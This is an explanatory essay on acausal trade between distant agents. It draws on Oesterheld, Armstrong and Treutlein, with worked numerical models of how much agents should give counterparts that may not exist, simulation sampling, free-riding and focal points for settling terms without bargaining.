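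In an infinite universe, any kind of agent that has some fixed chance of arising in each region exists somewhere, so T has to ask how common S's type is instead of whether it exists. An infinite universe also makes it hard to say that any act increases total value. CLR's post acknowledges this problem but points out that it affects nearly every view that judges acts by adding up their consequences.

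### What do they value?

Oesterheld sees two ways to learn about the values of distant agents. We can study people on Earth, especially those who accept superrationality. We can also study the processes that give agents their values, such as biological and cultural evolution, and try to predict what they would produce elsewhere. He thinks that studying the processes would be enough in principle but is probably too difficult in practice, so he suggests combining the two by starting with a value that humans hold and asking whether evolution would systematically favour it. If so, the value is probably common in the universe, whereas a value that is an accident of human history is probably rare. He warns that it would be easy to make up stories about why human values had to be universal.

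CLR's post defends using Earth as a sample by comparing worlds to television channels. A randomly chosen channel is more likely to resemble some other channels than to be unlike all of them. We can't say anything useful about worlds completely alien to us, so we may as well concentrate on those that resemble ours.

Humanity is a very small sample, though, because its billions of people share a planet, an ancestry and much of their history, so they are not independent observations. A commenter on the essay *Acausal normalcy* writes that their own values are one sample among countless others, and so should have only a minor influence on what they do. Oesterheld argues that because people on Earth value many different things, you have no reason to assume that your own values are the common ones. If everyone on your planet shared your values, you might be justified in giving little weight to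 any other particular set of values.

Only an agent's values about distant places matter for acausal trade. People often want different things for those close to them than for the world at large. Someone might support legalising cannabis but feel uncomfortable if their own spouse began to smoke it regularly. Oesterheld calls these near values and far values. T wants S to serve T's far values, so T should likewise serve S's far values.

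There is hardly any research on how people care about alien civilisations. Oesterheld therefore uses construal level theory, the psychological theory that people think more abstractly about things that are distant in space, time or social relation. In a 2013 study by Paul Bain and colleagues, participants imagined society in 2050 after changes such as the legalisation of marijuana, action on climate change or a large rise in the number of atheists. Their support for a change today depended much more on whether they thought it would make people more caring and moral than on its expected effects on crime, poverty or economic development. Oesterheld calls these results tentative. The researchers did not ask about overall welfare, and participants may have treated a caring society as a sign that people would be better off. Attitudes to a future society on Earth may also differ from attitudes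 to aliens.

Other research suggests that abstract thinking weakens people's preferences for loyalty, authority and purity. Oesterheld argues that these values are also hard to serve from a distance. Someone who respects their own group's authorities gains nothing from increased respect for another group's authorities, and may dislike it. Concern for welfare or fairness is less tied to a particular group.

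The agents that matter most are those that accept superrationality, and their values may not be typical. Oesterheld looked at which other views correlated with taking one box in Newcomb's problem in the 2014 survey of philosophers, but the strongest correlation he reports was only about 0.15. In surveys of LessWrong users, taking one box was about ten times as common as taking both. These users were overwhelmingly liberal and cared more about animals than most people in Western countries do. But people who take up an idea early are often unusual. For example, computer users in 1970 differed much more from the general population than computer users do today.

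Natural selection and social life give somewhat firmer grounds for estimating what agents want. On conventional views of physics, almost all agents have evolved or descend from agents that did. Oesterheld is reasonably confident that many of them care about satisfying the preferences of at least some other agents, such as innocent ones that can return a favour. Culture could influence which agents become superrational. He expects superrationality to appeal to open-minded, philosophical agents, because it is a strange idea with little practical use in daily life, and to agents whose values are unusual in their own society, because they have more to gain from cooperation. Later events might change the distribution of values again. Some civilisations may destroy themselves or choose not to spread through space, and their values should then count for less. Others may create artificial intelligences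 whose values differ from their own.

Simple preferences are easier to guess than complicated ones. If a preference depends on ten independent yes-or-no details and T has no evidence about any of them, T has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right. This would matter a lot if Eliezer Yudkowsky is right that human values are fragile, meaning that a world designed without one apparently small part of them could be almost worthless to us. In his example, an agent that understood everything about human values except boredom might fill the universe with repetitions of a single excellent experience.

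Oesterheld thinks values are less fragile than that. He would much prefer a boring world of repeated happiness to one full of suffering. He also thinks that a cooperator, unlike someone trying to give an AI exactly the right goals, doesn't have to satisfy one particular species. A slightly wrong guess will still benefit somebody if the values of evolved agents fill a compact region without large gaps, but it may benefit nobody if those values form small, isolated clusters. He doesn't claim to know which is true. A simple preference also isn't necessarily a common one. Oesterheld uses the wish for as many paperclips as possible as an example of a value system with no significant following.

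T also has to decide whether to serve what S wants now or what S would want if it were better informed. A thirsty woman who asks for a glass of water would not want it if she knew it was poisoned. But an agent that corrects other agents' preferences can easily shift them towards its own. Oesterheld imagines a mother who reasons that everyone would prefer her son to all other children if they spent enough time with him. In principle, T should correct S's preferences only in ways that S would accept, but it would be very hard for T to find out what those are.

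Oesterheld concludes that some actions do not yet require knowledge of other agents' values, such as doing more research or making sure that future AI systems reason well about cooperation. Other actions rely on the little we can infer about those values. Distant agents presumably care less than we do about the Bible or the United States and are more likely to share concerns such as justice, welfare and freedom, so he thinks we should probably put more effort into those concerns. A single act can serve many agents who share a concern, while more particular wishes usually have to be served separately for each agent. *Acausal normalcy* likewise recommends producing what many civilisations would value instead of looking for a single trading partner. Oesterheld admits that the case is not entirely clear, because some agents care only about their own particular concerns and would lose from a shift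 towards shared ones.

### Can they trade, and would they?

Even if T knows what S wants, T may be unable to provide it. Oesterheld imagines the Namuhs, a species in a distant universe who think a great deal about problems like Newcomb's but care only about Namuhs. Their bodies could not exist under our laws of physics, and they don't care about simulated Namuhs either, so we can do nothing for them. He also imagines a civilisation of brilliant mathematicians who want interesting mathematical discoveries but gain nothing when someone repeats one they have already made. We don't know what they have discovered, and they could probably work out anything we could. Both civilisations might reason as we do, yet we could do little or nothing for either. Most agents are probably easier to help. People who favour their own species, for example, usually care at least a little about some others.

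Whether S would trade depends on how it makes decisions. Agents with almost any goals could be superrational, but T can't infer from this how many are. Professional philosophers and LessWrong users differ so much over Newcomb's problem that a survey of one group on one planet is a poor guide to how distant agents decide.

Evolution might produce agents that cooperate superrationally. Oesterheld describes a planet where near-copies of agents regularly play cooperation games with each other, and agents with higher payoffs leave more copies. Agents that cooperate with near-copies and defect against everyone else would spread. Human relatives resemble each other to some extent, so something similar could have happened on Earth.

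The way people play the prisoner's dilemma hints that they may have acausal intuitions. In experiments that Oesterheld cites, participants defected 97% of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 84% when they knew the other player had cooperated, and 63% when they didn't know. This fits acausal reasoning because learning the other player's choice, like hearing the postal worker's news, removes the evidential reason to cooperate. The standard explanation, however, is that people are being irrational, and Oesterheld leans towards thinking that they have no strong acausal intuitions in everyday life. If so, T shouldn't assume that most evolved agents would trade with it.

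### Do they expect an agent like you?

S can't observe T either. In another post in his *Acausal trade* series, Armstrong stresses that other agents have only statistical information about what might exist. They may have estimated how often life evolves, and perhaps run some simulations, but they know nothing about you in particular, so they wouldn't know if you were very unusual, even though you would.

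Consider an invented case. Your type makes up either 10% or 0.1% of all agents, and before taking your own existence into account you consider the two equally likely. The total number of agents is the same either way. You would be 100 times as likely to find yourself among your type if it made up 10% of agents. Updating in proportion gives

- a probability of 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.001), or about 99%, that your type makes up 10% of agents;
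- an expected share of 0.99 × 10% + 0.01 × 0.1%, or about 9.9%.

Your own existence has nearly doubled your estimate of your type's share, but an agent of another type does not have that evidence. If it keeps the even odds, it expects your type's share to be 5.05%. If it updates on its own existence, its estimate falls slightly, to about 4.8%, because the other types make up 99.9% of agents if yours is rare and only 90% if yours is common.

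The calculation uses the self-sampling assumption, which is that you should reason as if you were a random draw from all the agents that exist. The main alternative, the self-indication assumption, is that you should reason as if you were a random draw from all the agents that might exist, which favours hypotheses with more agents in your position. The two agree in this example because the total is fixed, but they can disagree when it varies. Suppose you initially think it equally likely that your type makes up 10% of a population of 1,000 or 0.1% of a population of 1,000,000. The small population would contain 100 agents of your type and the large one 1,000. Under the self-sampling assumption, you would still expect a share of about 9.9%. Under the self-indication assumption, the large population is ten times as likely as the small one, so you would expect a share of only about 1%. You might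 instead hold that you have learned only that at least one agent of your type exists. In a vast universe, you would have expected that under either hypothesis, so your estimate would remain at about 5%.

If you do update, you have to remember that others have not done the same. Suppose a counterpart would help your type only if it expected your type to make up at least 7% of agents. You would expect help based on your own estimate of 9.9%, but the counterpart estimates about 5% and gives nothing. Armstrong concludes that you would trade much only with agents of your own type, since only they can make the same update. If they also share your values, as members of Treutlein's types do, you have nothing to gain by trading with them.

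Trade therefore requires each agent to give the other a high enough chance of existing. Suppose T gives S a 60% chance of existing, while S gives T only a 5% chance. S's estimate is below the 10% it needs, so S keeps everything, even if it's sure that any T would return the favour. T can work this out if it considers what S believes. T's own gift then makes no difference to what it should expect from S, so T should keep everything too, however sure it is that S exists.

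Drescher argued, however, that the agent you help need not be the one that helps you. If so, the two agents need not expect each other. Suppose that A can help only B, B can help only C, and C can help only A. A may have reason to help B even if B has never imagined an agent like A, because A's benefit comes from C. In an invitation to comment on a draft of his paper, Oesterheld adds that the others don't need to check whether you have helped them, just as a player facing a copy of itself doesn't need to check what the copy did. But A gains nothing from joining unless some agent in the group thinks A is likely enough to exist to be worth helping.

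Unusual agents therefore gain less from acausal trade, but Armstrong points out that they also have less reason to take part. He imagines a group of humans who all want the same thing and choose one member to make all their decisions. By coincidence, they choose you, and your way of making decisions has no connection with anyone else's. Distant agents can't know this, so they treat humanity according to what they expect of typical humans. Your refusal to trade wouldn't change that. If your values also differ from those of the other humans, you have even more reason to refuse, since distant agents aren't trying to benefit you. The group can't exploit this deliberately, because distant agents could anticipate a plan to put someone like you in charge.

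Every agent is unusual if you describe it in enough detail, but only the unusual features that affect the trade matter. An unusual goal needn't change how an agent reasons, but it does matter to someone trying to give the agent what it wants. Armstrong thinks there may be no acausal trade at all if every agent is unusual enough and their utility functions differ enough. Oesterheld hopes that many agents share a few broad concerns. This is important because, if they do, a distant agent could serve those concerns without having imagined any particular beneficiary.

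### Sampling civilisations by simulation

An agent with enough computing power could estimate who exists and what they want by simulating the development of many different civilisations. With 1,000 random simulations, it would still have about a 37% chance of missing a type that makes up 0.1% of civilisations. With a million, it would find about 1,000 examples of that type.

Sampling might also remove your advantage in knowing that you exist. If your type made up 10% of civilisations, another civilisation would find about ten examples in a hundred simulations. If it made up 0.1%, there would probably be none. But the simulator needs to know the right laws of physics and starting conditions. If it's uncertain about those, it has to assume an answer before running the simulations.

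In *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, Tom Davidson argues that our world is just what a trader would want to simulate, because its inhabitants are about to develop the ability to commit themselves to deals. He adds that even a simulation of Earth run for entertainment or social science would reveal who ends up with power, what they value and whether they want to trade acausally, and that traders could buy this information from neighbours in their own universe.

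Information collected for another purpose could be a biased sample. One commenter suggests that people who simulate worlds for entertainment might rerun an event ten times and keep the most entertaining result. Another points out that people produce information useful to others much more often than they sell it.

A more serious objection is that there are too many civilisations to simulate them all. Each civilisation could examine only a sample and decide how to trade based on the sample's statistics. Those it hasn't examined could then take the benefits without giving anything in return, and if enough of them did so, trade might collapse. This is the free-rider problem, which also makes public goods hard to fund. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* suggests that taxation can solve it on a large scale, but civilisations that can't reach each other can't tax each other.

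According to a reply under Davidson's post, every civilisation could be in another civilisation's sample. If each simulates a million others, each is simulated a million times on average, however many civilisations there are. A civilisation could choose to help only those in its sample that it sees helping the civilisations in their own samples.

An example with invented numbers shows why this rule would help. Suppose there are a billion civilisations, and each simulates a million others at random. Each has one unit of resources, worth 1 to itself if kept and 3 to whoever receives it. Under a statistical policy, each civilisation gives in proportion to the share of givers in its sample and spreads the gift evenly over all civilisations. Under an individual policy, it divides its unit among the civilisations in its sample, but gives nothing to those that keep theirs. If everyone else follows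 the policy, the results for one civilisation are as follows.

| | It gives its unit | It keeps its unit |
|---|---|---|
| Others use the statistical policy | 3 | Almost 4 |
| Others use the individual policy | About 3 | 1 |

Under the statistical policy, a free-rider reduces the share of givers by one-millionth in each of the million samples that contain it. The others together give one unit less, but the loss is spread over a billion civilisations, so the free-rider hardly notices it. Under the individual policy, only the million civilisations that simulated the free-rider might have helped it, and none of them do. Even a causal decision theorist may have a reason to give under this policy. One participant in the discussion thinks causal decision theory allows trade based on simulation, probably because a civilisation that might itself be in a simulation could cause the simulator to reward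 it.

The individual policy is much more demanding, because a simulator has to find out how each civilisation treats those it simulates. That depends on how those civilisations treat the ones they simulate, and so on. According to *Acausal normalcy*, civilisations could avoid endless nested simulations by using formal proofs about each other, much as FairBot does. They would also have to settle on the policy. If nobody gives anything, a civilisation that follows the individual policy sees no givers in its sample and gives nothing either. The participant who proposed the policy wondered whether civilisations could reach the outcome in which everyone gives.

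The same participant suggested a way to guarantee trade in both directions. When a civilisation you are simulating starts running its own simulations, you make sure your universe is among the worlds it examines, so that it can see how you behave and respond. But the real civilisation may never have examined your universe. You can therefore use the simulated version's response to predict what the real one will do for you only if the real one also helps civilisations it has never examined.

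## How much should an agent give a counterpart that may not exist?

In the time-and-space example, T could only make a gift or withhold it, so the probability that S exists had to pass a threshold for T to give. Most favours can vary in size, and the first part of a favour often takes little sacrifice. A gardener with a large plot can grow a few of a neighbour's favourite flowers and barely notice the lost space, but giving up half the plot would be a large sacrifice. An agent with such options has to decide how much to give, and it should expect its counterpart to face the same decision.

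### Two equally likely agents

In Armstrong's 2017 model, T and S can each raise the other's utility by giving up some of their own. Once T has given *x* units, giving a little more lowers T's own utility by *x* per unit, so T loses almost nothing on the first addition and more on each later one. Giving *y* units lowers T's utility by *y*²/2 in total, the area of a triangle with base *y* and height *y*. The same is true for S.

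Suppose first that S and T both certainly exist, and that their choices are linked so that each gives as much as the other. An agent that gives an extra unit then also receives one. Giving more is worthwhile until the giver's loss reaches 1 per extra unit, which happens when each has given 1. Each agent then loses 0.5 by giving and gains 1 by receiving, for a net gain of 0.5.

Now suppose each agent assigns a probability of *q* that the other exists. T knows that it exists, so it is unsure only whether S does.

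1. If both agents follow a policy of giving *y*, T pays *y*²/2 whether or not S exists.
2. T receives *y* only if S exists, so it can expect *qy*.
3. Each extra unit is worth *q* to T on average, so T should stop when the cost reaches *q* per unit. By then it has given *q*.
4. T has paid *q*²/2 and can expect *q* × *q*, or *q*², in return. Its expected gain is *q*² − *q*²/2, which is *q*²/2.

S makes the same calculation about T.

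| Existence probability | Each agent gives | Cost of giving | Expected benefit | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |

Halving the existence probability *q* cuts the gain to a quarter, and dividing it by ten cuts the gain to a hundredth. Armstrong calls this the double decrease. When *q* falls, S is less likely to exist, and an S that does exist gives less because it is less sure that T exists. This holds however T should account for its own existence when estimating *q*, because it concerns how the gain changes with *q*.

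The agents must give less for the exchange to remain worthwhile. If both still gave a full unit when *q* was 0.5, each would lose 0.5 by giving and expect to gain 0.5 in return. With *q* at 0.1, each would lose 0.4 on average. Even gifts of the right size are usually wasted when *q* is low. If *q* is 0.1, T has a 90% chance of ending up 0.005 worse off and a 10% chance of ending up 0.095 better off.

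The third step relies on the link between the agents' choices. A weaker link or more doubt about what the other agent wants has the same effect as a lower probability that the other agent exists. If these doubts together leave each agent with a 27% chance of getting something useful in return, each gives 0.27 and gains about 0.036, which is 7% of what it would gain with certainty.

In this model, T loses almost nothing by giving the first part of a gift, so it should give something however small *q* is. This would change if the exchange also involved a fixed loss. If T loses 0.001 units working out what S wants, the exchange is worthwhile only if *q*²/2 is more than 0.001, so *q* must be above about 4.5%. At a probability of 1%, T would lose twenty times as much on that work as it could expect to gain.

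### When one agent is more likely than the other

Suppose T exists with probability 0.8 and S with probability 0.2, and that neither agent's existence makes the other's more or less likely. In a later post in his series *Acausal trade*, Armstrong considers a rule under which the agents maximise the summed utility of those that exist. A unit of utility given to S counts only if S exists, so T stops giving when it would lose 0.2 units for each unit S would gain, while S stops when its own loss would reach 0.8.

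T gives up 0.2²/2, or 0.02, and has a 0.2 chance of receiving 0.8, which is worth 0.16 on average. Its expected gain is 0.14. S also expects to receive 0.16, because it has a 0.8 chance of receiving 0.2. But S gives up 0.8²/2, or 0.32, so its expected loss is 0.16.

S does badly because it gives a lot, thinking T probably exists, and gets little back from T, which thinks S probably doesn't. Given what each agent loses by giving, the rule leaves the less likely agent worse off than it would be without trade whenever it is less than half as likely to exist as the other. If S's probability were 0.5 instead of 0.2, S would gain 0.08 and T would gain 0.275.

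Armstrong also describes agents that join an exchange only if they expect to benefit from it themselves. An S of this kind would refuse the rule. If T can predict the refusal, T also has no reason to give, and neither gains anything. Yet other exchanges would benefit both.

| Exchange | T's expected gain | S's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| T gives 0.2, S gives 0.8 | 0.14 | −0.16 |
| T gives 0.4, S gives 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
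| T gives 0.33, S gives 0.48 | 0.042 | 0.149 |
| Neither gives anything | 0 | 0 |

In the second exchange, T gives up 0.08 for an expected 0.12, and S gives up 0.18 for an expected 0.32. Both would do slightly better with the smaller gifts in the third exchange. Many other pairs of gifts would also make both better off, so the agents would still have to settle on one pair without talking.

The rule that S refuses produces more in total if we weight each agent's gain by its chance of existing. The first exchange is then worth 0.8 × 0.14 − 0.2 × 0.16, or 0.08, and the second is worth 0.06. But S loses from the first exchange and has no reason to accept that once it knows that it exists. Weights fixed before anyone exists would give different results, and Armstrong finds no double decrease under them.

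He also mentions a variant that favours the agents most likely to exist. One way to do this is to count each agent's utility only if the agent exists, and also multiply it by the agent's probability of existing. With the same probabilities, T would then stop giving at a loss of 0.05 per unit (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8), and S at a loss of 3.2 (0.8 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2). S would give 64 times as much as T and lose about 5 units on average, so an S that wanted to benefit would refuse this variant too.

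The agents' chances of existing may also depend on each other. T should then use the probability that S exists given that T does, which is the probability that both exist divided by the probability that T exists. Suppose each agent has a 50% chance of existing. If the two are independent, each assigns the other a probability of 0.5 and can expect to gain 0.125. If the same conditions tend to produce both, and there is a 40% chance that both exist, each assigns the other a probability of 0.8 and can expect to gain 0.32. If only one of them can ever exist, whichever does exist knows that the other does not and should give nothing, even though each had a 50% chance of existing.

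### Several possible counterparts

An agent that is unsure who exists will usually consider several types of counterpart. Suppose T assigns three types probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and each type assigns T the same probability in return. If T can help each type in a different way, and helping one doesn't make it harder to help the others, it can treat them as three separate exchanges. It gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively, and expects gains of 0.125, 0.045 and 0.005. More than 70% of the total gain of 0.175 comes from the most likely type.

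If the gifts all draw on the same resources, giving to one type increases what T loses by giving to another. Suppose T loses *y*²/2 by giving a total of *y*, however it divides the gifts. T can then expect 0.5 in return for a unit given to the likeliest type but only 0.1 for a unit given to the least likely, though it loses the same amount either way. T should therefore deal only with the likeliest type, and its expected gain is 0.125.

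T does much better if a single gift can serve all three types. Each unit it gives then brings an expected return of 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9, if the other types give in the same way. T gives 0.9 and expects to gain 0.9²/2 = 0.405.

The differences grow as the counterparts become more numerous and less likely. The table shows T's expected gain in three cases where the expected number of counterparts is one.

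| Possible counterparts | Separate gifts with separate costs | Separate gifts from the same resources | One gift that serves them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that certainly exists | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 types, each with a 10% chance | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 100 types, each with a 1% chance | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 0.5 |

The expected number of counterparts is therefore a poor guide to the value of trade. A hundred unlikely types offer T almost nothing if their wishes are unrelated, but if they share a wish, together they are worth as much as one certain counterpart. This supports Oesterheld's suggestion that cooperators should concentrate on broad, shared concerns, as long as such concerns exist.

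A similar distinction applies when T knows which agents exist. Armstrong finds that if agents make a separate gift to each counterpart, and give something up separately for each gift, every additional counterpart known to exist adds 0.5 to every agent's gain. The gain is then proportional to the number of counterparts, so there is no double decrease. The double decrease returns if agents can help several others at once and give up less than they would by helping them one at a time. If T can help two counterparts known to exist with a single gift, its gain is 2, and losing one of them reduces that gain to 0.5.

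### Many agents of each type

Armstrong's model has one agent of each kind. In a very large universe, each type might have millions of members, and T must consider what the other members of its own type do as well. Treutlein gives a general expression for what an agent of type *t* can expect when every agent follows a plan that assigns one action to each type:

*U*(*t*) = *u*(*t*, *t*) + (*n* − 1) × Σ *p*(*j* given *t*) × *u*(*j*, *t*)

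Here *n* is the number of agents, *u*(*j*, *t*) is the utility that one agent of type *j* produces for an agent of type *t*, and *p*(*j* given *t*) is the probability that an agent of type *t* assigns to any other agent being of type *j*. The sum Σ runs over all types, including *t* itself. The first term is therefore the utility the agent produces for itself, and the rest is the utility it can expect from everyone else.

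The expression requires additive utility, so it suits someone who wants to maximize total welfare but not someone who cares about average welfare across the universe. It also assumes that only an agent's type matters, not where in the universe the agent is.

To find out whether a compromise benefits type *t*, we subtract what it would get if every type served only itself. When *n* is large, the agent's own contribution is negligible, and type *t* gains if

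Σ *p*(*j* given *t*) × (extra utility from each agent of type *j*) > *p*(*t* given *t*) × (utility lost from each agent of type *t*)

where the sum on the left now leaves out type *t*. The summary of Treutlein's paper prints the left-hand side with its sign reversed, but the inequality that he proves later in the paper has the signs the right way round.

The right-hand side is what T loses because members of its own type also do less for their shared goal when they join the compromise. T's own sacrifice is only one among perhaps millions, but the combined sacrifice grows with the number of members, so T's loss depends on how common its type is.

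In Treutlein's two-type example, each agent can produce 3 units for its own type or compromise by producing 2 units for each type. If every agent compromises, an agent gains 2 units from each agent of the other type and loses 1 unit from each other agent of its own type. With 1,000 other agents, half of each type, it gains 1,000 units and loses 501, including 1 from its own action, for a net gain of 499. If 800 of the others belonged to its own type, it would gain only 400 and lose 801. The compromise benefits an agent if it expects its own type to make up less than about two-thirds of the others.

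A commenter on the LessWrong explainer *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs* adds that an agent can probably contribute more to a common effort when the other agents' values are more diverse. The commenter says this effect is strong enough in some models to reverse whether a larger share of agents with your own values favours cooperating or defecting. If so, you can't decide whether to cooperate from that share alone, because how much each agent can contribute may change with it.

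Treutlein's condition also treats a type's probability and its usefulness as interchangeable. A type with a 1% weight that would produce 10 units for you affects your decision as much as a type with a 10% weight that would produce 1 unit. If you assign a type no weight, it can't benefit you, however generous it would be.

In Armstrong's model, any doubt about the counterpart reduces the size of the gift, but some doubts matter less when there are many agents. Suppose there are 1,000 other agents, half of each type, and only 1% of each type would join the compromise while the rest would ignore you. Compared with a case where everyone joins, your expected gain from the other type falls from 1,000 to 10, and your expected loss from your own type's cooperation falls from 500 to 5. After subtracting the 1 unit you lose by cooperating yourself, you still gain 4. In a universe with billions of agents,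 that unit is negligible, so doubt that applies equally to every type doesn't affect whether you should cooperate, but doubt that applies mainly to the other types is still a reason not to.

This advantage of large numbers requires many agents of each type. Treutlein points out that if there were about as many types as agents, the expected number of agents of any one type would stay roughly constant as the universe grew. What an agent itself gives up would then matter again, and its position would be closer to that of T and S in Armstrong's model.

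### How fast the gains disappear

Treutlein uses his expression to test the double decrease in a model with two types. Each agent divides a fixed amount of resources between its own type's goal and the other's, and expects its own type to be at least as common as the other. He chooses a symmetrical compromise and compares it with what each type would get if every agent served only its own type's goal.

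In his first case, the utility an agent produces is the square root of the resources it invests. Suppose each agent thinks any other agent has a 25% chance of being the other type. The best symmetrical plan is for each agent to spend 90% of its resources on its own type and 10% on the other. With one unit of resources, it produces about 0.949 units of utility for its own type and 0.316 for the other. An agent can expect 0.75 × 0.949 + 0.25 × 0.316, or 0.791, from every other agent. Without the compromise it would expect 0.75, so it gains 5.4%.

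In his second case, utility is the logarithm of the resources invested, so every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of utility, whether from 10 to 100 or from 10 million to 100 million. The first part of an agent's resources produces far more utility than the last, so agents have much more to gain from trade. His formulas give the following gains, as a percentage of what each type would get alone.

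| Belief that another agent is of the other type | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns, 100 units of resources | Logarithmic returns, a billion units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 25% | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 9.4% |
| 1% | 0.005% | None | 0.7% |

With square-root returns, a fall in the belief from 10% to 1% reduces the gain by a factor of about 120. This is close to the hundredfold fall in Armstrong's model, and the two models are nearly the same for small gifts. If an agent with one unit of resources produces *y* units of utility for the other type, it uses *y*² of its resources and can produce √(1 − *y*²) for its own. When *y* is small, that is about 1 − *y*²/2, so giving *y* reduces the agent's own utility by about *y*²/2, as it does for T and S.

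With logarithmic returns and a billion units of resources, the same fall in the belief reduces the gain by a factor of only about 13. The best plan in this case is for each agent to give the other type a share of its resources equal to its belief, so an agent with a 10% belief gives 10%. This reduces the utility it produces for its own type by only about 0.5%. The gift is 100 million units, which produce 89% as much utility for the other type as the full billion would. If the belief falls to 1%, the gift shrinks to 10 million units, but those still produce 78% as much. Each counterpart's help therefore remains almost as valuable when counterparts become less common, and the second half of the double decrease nearly disappears.

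Treutlein links this case to Eric Drexler's 2019 idea of a "Paretotopia", in which resources are so plentiful that securing the gains from cooperation matters far more than getting a larger share of them. The amount of resources matters because an agent with 100 units and a 1% belief would give only 1 unit, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so there would be no gain.

If returns don't diminish, the square-root case overstates how much an agent should give. Suppose each unit of resources always produces one unit of utility for either type. An agent whose own type is more common then loses more than it gains by moving a unit to the other type. This holds even if it assigns the other type a 49% probability. How much to give an unlikely counterpart therefore depends heavily on the agents' goals, and agents may know little about how returns diminish for goals other than their own. Treutlein's examples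 are toy models in which both types have the same resources and returns, and he leaves asymmetrical cases to future work.

The fall in these examples comes from disagreement about which type is common, since each agent believes its own is. Treutlein contrasts this with a case where everyone agrees that one type makes up 75% of agents and the other 25%. With square-root returns and no compromise, members of the common type can expect 0.75 from every other agent, and members of the rare type 0.25. He uses a standard bargaining rule to select a compromise, which raises these figures to about 0.92 and 0.39, gains of 23% and 56%. A rare type can therefore benefit a lot from trade if its members accept that they are rare. If they instead believe their own type makes up 75% of agents, the 5.4% in the table applies.

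All of these results assume that the agents share a prior, which each agent updates on its own type. Treutlein says that dropping this assumption could reduce the gains further or break the analysis completely. His calculations also ignore uncertainty about which compromise the other agents will choose.

### A small chance of many counterparts

An agent may think that counterparts of some type probably don't exist, but that there would be many if they did. Compare a 1% chance of 100 counterparts with the certainty of one. Suppose the counterparts all have the same goals, and each would produce one unit of something T wants.

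If T's utility is the number of units, a 1% chance of 100 counterparts is as good as one certain counterpart, because 1% of 100 is 1. T should be willing to give up as much for the first as for the second, although the first has a 99% chance of yielding nothing. If T's utility is the square root of the total number of units in the universe, 100 units are worth only 10, so the small chance is worth 0.1, while the certain counterpart is still worth 1. With a utility function that flattens out faster, such as the logarithm of one plus the number of units, the small chance is worth about a fifteenth as much as the certainty.

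These returns diminish with the total across all places, so help in one place is worth less if there is already plenty elsewhere. In Treutlein's examples, returns diminish within each agent's own part of the universe, which makes trade more attractive, and the utilities from different parts are then added up. Treutlein's expression doesn't apply here because utility is no longer additive.

T's gift may also be worth less to each counterpart when there are many of them. Suppose each has already produced one unit of what they all want, and they too value the square root of the total. If there is one counterpart, a unit from T raises its utility from 1 to 1.41. If there are 100, the same unit raises each one's utility only from 10 to about 10.05. With more counterparts, T would therefore get help from more agents but have less to offer each of them in return.

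## What terms could they settle on without bargaining?

T and S can both have good reason to trade and still end up with a bad exchange. Suppose again that T exists with probability 0.8 and S with probability 0.2. Both expect to gain if T gives 0.4 and S gives 0.6, and to gain less if T gives 0.1 and S gives 0.2. If T has the larger exchange in mind and S the smaller, T gives 0.4 and S gives 0.2. T then gives up 0.08 for an expected 0.04, so it would have done better not to trade.

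Ordinary traders avoid this by bargaining until they agree on terms, but T and S have to arrive at the same terms separately. Looking for a dependency equilibrium doesn't help them choose, because nearly every exchange that benefits both agents is a dependency equilibrium.

### Focal points

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling suggested that people who can't talk to each other can still coordinate by choosing an option that stands out, now called a focal point or Schelling point. *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (2020) loosely describes a focal point as a way of playing a game that strikes the players as clearly right. Talking wouldn't automatically solve the coordination problem. The same paper notes that all the original equilibria remain, since players can ignore what they hear.

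Oesterheld gives a variation on Hofstadter's prize game in which each person who replies wins a billion dollars, but only if exactly five of the twenty players reply. If the players' positions are identical, they again have to leave their replies to chance, and they succeed at most about 20% of the time. But if each player's letter has a different number from 1 to 20 on the back, and they all decide before looking that only numbers 1 to 5 will reply, they are certain to succeed. The set 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 stands out more than a set like 3, 7, 8, 11, 12. A player who expects the others to notice this has a reason to follow the rule, even if her choice isn't correlated with theirs.

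Many focal points are local conventions, such as driving on the right. Agents in distant universes share no conventions, and Oesterheld compares them to strangers from different societies who meet in a narrow alley and cannot know which side to pass on. According to *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), guaranteeing a unique focal point requires strong assumptions. The players must agree on how much each option stands out and must break ties the same way, for example by preferring whichever option is unique, central or extreme. T and S therefore need terms that would stand out to any competent reasoner, whatever its history, which is why people who write about acausal trade look for them in mathematics.

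### Alice and Bob

Treutlein adapts an example from Armstrong in which Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each can divide their units between Alice's goal and Bob's goal in any proportion. Alice's utility is the total number of units spent on her goal. Bob's goal has diminishing returns, so he gets √(2*x*) from each person who spends *x* units on it, and his utility is the sum of the two amounts.

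If each serves only their own goal, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. Bob's fifth unit adds only about 0.33 to his utility, whereas the first unit from Alice would add 1.41. They can both do better:

1. Suppose they spend *s* units on Bob in total. Alice then gets the remaining 15 − *s*, whoever spends them.
2. Because each person's spending on Bob has diminishing returns, he gets the most from *s* units if Alice and Bob each spend half. Each half gives him √*s*, so he gets 2√*s*.
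3. Alice gains if 15 − *s* is more than 10, and Bob gains if 2√*s* is more than √10. Both gain whenever *s* is between 2.5 and 5.

Each of them should therefore spend the same amount on Bob, somewhere between 1.25 and 2.5 units. At the lower end Alice gets 12.5 and Bob gains nothing, while at the upper end Bob gets 4.47 and Alice gains nothing. All of these deals are Pareto optimal, meaning nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse, so they can't choose between them on efficiency alone.

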